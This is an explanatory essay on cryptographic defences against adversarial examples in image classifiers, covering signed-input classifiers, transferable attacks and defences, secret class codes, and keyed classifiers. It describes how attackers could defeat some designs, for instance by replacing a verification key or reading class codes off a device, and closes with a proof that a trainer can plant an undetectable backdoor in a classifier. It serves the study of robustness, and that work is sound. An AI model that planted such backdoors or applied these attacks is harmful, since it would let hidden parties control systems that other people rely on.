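A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the private signing key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, no efficient program can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

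Garg and colleagues start with any classification problem whose ordinary classifier h has adversarial examples. In the simplest version of their construction, whoever supplies the inputs signs each one. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid. Otherwise, it refuses to answer and reports tampering. An attacker who changes x would have to forge a signature for the changed input.

An attacker with unlimited time can try every possible signature until one is valid. Suppose changing 20 bits of x fools h and a signature has 300 bits. The attacker then succeeds by changing at most 320 bits, so adversarial examples still exist close to x.

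This version is flawed as a learning problem because the developer needs the verification key as well as the examples. In the final version, each example has its own new key pair and includes the verification key. An attacker could then create another key pair, sign the changed input and replace the verification key. To prevent this, the construction stores the verification key in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even after many bits change. If the code tolerates 1,000 changed bits, the efficient attacker fails at any budget up to 1,000, while the unlimited attacker still needs to change only 320.

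The simplest version of the classifier holds one public verification key, and the final version holds none. An attacker who opens the device finds only a program that anyone may read. Whoever produced the input holds the signing key and can delete it after one use. This goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle, which lets the defender keep a secret key.

### Who would sign a photograph?

A car's camera could sign its pictures, and a classifier that accepted only signed pictures would detect any change made between the camera and the computer. But the camera would have to hold the signing key, so the car's owner would have physical access to it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't need the key, because the camera signs its picture of the altered sign.

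The proof also holds only if the attacker stays within the perturbation budget. An attacker who ignores the budget can replace the whole input, including the verification key. For a real product, the simplest version, with one fixed verification key, would therefore be safer than the final version.

Another obstacle is that a car's classifier can't always refuse to label an input. Garg and colleagues give a second construction for classifiers that must always choose a label, but its labels have nothing to do with pictures. The label is 1 if the input carries a valid signature and 0 if it carries a random string. The input repeats the signature many times, and one valid copy is enough for a 1. An efficient attacker can't turn a 0 into a 1 without forging a signature, or a 1 into a 0 without spoiling every copy.

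They also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose efficient attackers fool some classifier noticeably less often than unlimited ones do, and an efficient program can generate the examples. Then a program can quickly generate puzzles that have solutions but that no efficient program can solve. This would imply that P ≠ NP, which is unproved. Any proof of this kind of robustness must therefore rest on an unproved assumption, as the signature proof does. A proof for a keyed classifier would need one too, because anyone with the key can find its adversarial examples.

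### An attack on every defender, or a defence against every attacker

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, studies classification problems in general instead of constructing a specific one. The attacker has no perturbation budget and may send any input, but the defender may flag inputs that look unnatural. The paper measures the attacker and the defender by the size of the circuit each needs, which is roughly the number of computing steps.

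A transferable attack is a single procedure that works against every defender up to a given size without seeing any of their models. The defenders must often mislabel its inputs, yet flag them as suspicious about as often as they flag natural inputs. Either condition alone is easy to meet, because classifiers often mislabel nonsense inputs, and natural inputs meet the second condition by definition.

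In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes a model with a low error rate and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps secret a string that the rule uses. The attacker studies the model and the rule, then sends inputs. For every attacker up to a given size, either the model labels most of these inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs.

The main theorem for classification is that every problem a developer can learn in somewhat fewer than √S steps has a transferable attack of size about S that beats all defenders smaller than about √S, a defence of size about S that withstands all attackers smaller than about √S, or both. The formal version covers problems with two labels. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) had needed a third possibility, a watermark that lets a model's owner prove ownership.

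The proof treats the contest as a game with a payoff for every pair of small attacker and small defender. The payoff is high when the defender labels the attacker's inputs correctly or can tell them from natural ones. By a theorem of John von Neumann, each side has a best random mixture of strategies. A mixture of about √S circuits is nearly as good, and each circuit has about √S steps, so the winner needs about S steps in total. If the payoff under best play is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the defender can use their mixture to check the published model. The defender tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag inputs that the mixture classifies as unnatural or inputs that it labels differently from the model.

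With this quadratic gap, the defender might need 10²⁴ steps to withstand an attacker who uses 10¹². A processor that performs 10¹⁴ steps a second would finish the attack in a hundredth of a second and the defence in about 300 years.

The guarantees are also modest. With the error parameter at 1%, the attack only has to make defenders wrong on 10% of its inputs. The defence has to keep the model's error below 25%, or flag the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs by at least 0.005 percentage points. At that minimum difference, 20,000 malicious inputs would change the expected number of flags by one.

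### When the secret helps the attacker

Gluch and colleagues also use public-key encryption to build a problem that has a transferable attack. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Each natural input consists of the public key, a bit in plain text and the same bit encrypted. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, which a classifier can read from the plain-text copy.

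The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another random bit next to it. The two bits differ half the time. If the encrypted bit is 1 and the plain bit is 0, for example, the correct label is 1 but the classifier answers 0. No efficient defender can label these inputs noticeably better than by guessing, or detect that anything is wrong, because either would require breaking the encryption. The attack takes hardly any computation.

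In the signature construction, the attacker fails because they lack the key, whereas here the defender lacks the private key that would let them label every input correctly. Hiding a secret from both sides can therefore help either side, if the other is the one that needs it.

The same trick works on any classification problem with two labels. It attaches an encrypted 0 to every natural input and defines the correct label so that an encrypted 1 would flip it. Natural inputs keep their labels, but the altered problem has a transferable attack. This doesn't show that classifying photographs has a transferable attack, since no hidden bit changes what a photograph depicts.

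Other problems have a defence that needs no secret. Suppose the label is 1 for every whole number above some unknown threshold and 0 for the rest, and the training examples show that 40 has label 0 and 43 has label 1. The defender flags 41 and 42, because the examples don't determine their labels, and knows the label of every other number. Even an unlimited attacker who knows the training examples can't cause an error without raising a flag.

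### A conditional proof for a secret inside the classifier

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) describes a system closer to keyed image classifiers. It runs on a server, reveals only labels and hides random choices made before training. The system consists of many yes/no classifiers, and for each one the developer tosses a coin for every class to decide whether that class's pictures count as "yes" or "no". The resulting list of yeses and noes is the class's secret code. The system compares the answers for a new picture with all the codes and picks the class with the closest code, or abstains if none is close enough.

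Shi and colleagues prove that any successful attack on the whole system would yield a change that fools a single, randomly relabelled yes/no classifier almost every time. If, as they assume, no such change exists, the error rate under attack approaches twice the ordinary error rate as the number of classes grows. They don't prove this assumption but support it with two kinds of transfer attack on CIFAR-10.

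The proof holds only if the attacker chooses all queries in advance, so it does not cover Square and HopSkipJump, which base each query on earlier answers. It also does not cover an attacker who opens the device. That attacker could run training pictures of each class through the yes/no classifiers and recover the class's code from each classifier's majority answer.

### What each argument needs

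The table sets the proofs beside the two keyed transformations. The last column assumes that the attacker can read everything on the device.

| Design | Who holds the secret | What the argument needs | What the device reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed inputs (Garg and colleagues) | Whoever signs the input | Unforgeable signatures, inputs that arrive signed, a limited budget | Nothing secret |
| Published model, private rule (Gluch and colleagues) | The defender | A much smaller attacker who never sees the flags or the private string | The private string |
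| Secret class codes (Shi and colleagues) | The server | The unproved assumption, queries chosen in advance | The codes |
| Block-wise shuffling | The classifier | No way to find a substitute for the permutation | The permutation |
| LINAC | The classifier | No way to find a good substitute for the encoding | The small network's starting weights |

Shuffling doesn't meet its requirement even when the device stays closed, because an attacker with the weights can train a substitute. The question is open for LINAC, because the substitute that Rusu and colleagues trained was imperfect and nobody has shown that finding a better one is as hard as any recognised mathematical problem.

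Signatures and shuffling differ in whether an attacker can learn from a nearly correct guess. A nearly correct signature is simply invalid and gives a forger no information about how to improve it, whereas a network trained on shuffled pictures gives gradually better answers as the guessed permutation improves, and gradient descent can follow that improvement. Key length doesn't explain the difference. Taran and colleagues recommended a key with at least as much entropy (randomness) as the picture itself, to rule out guessing, but a signing key can be far shorter than the input it protects.

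LINAC also does a lot of computation on each picture after it arrives. Gluch and colleagues prove that such computation can make a defence stronger, but only on specially built problems where an input has many valid answers. For classification, they show how to convert a defence of this kind into a published model with a private rule, using about the same total computation.

### What no theorem covers for natural images

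Garg and colleagues list natural problems such as image classification as an open question, and Rusu and colleagues repeat this. Gluch and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't identify which of the two outcomes holds for photographs. The theorem also concerns families of problems with ever longer inputs, in which every possible input has a correct label. CIFAR-10 images have a fixed size, and an image of random noise has no correct label among the ten classes.

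There is also no theorem for the case that designers of keyed classifiers care about, in which the attacker has the weights but not the key and may change each colour value by at most 8 levels. None of these proofs covers a classifier that uses its secret on a device whose memory the attacker can read.

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes robustness for modern large-scale systems as "far from reach", and the theory needed to prove it as even further behind. It also cites a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that lets them control its output with tiny changes to the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor. A classifier can therefore have a hidden weakness that only someone with the secret can exploit, but everyone else can still use ordinary adversarial examples.
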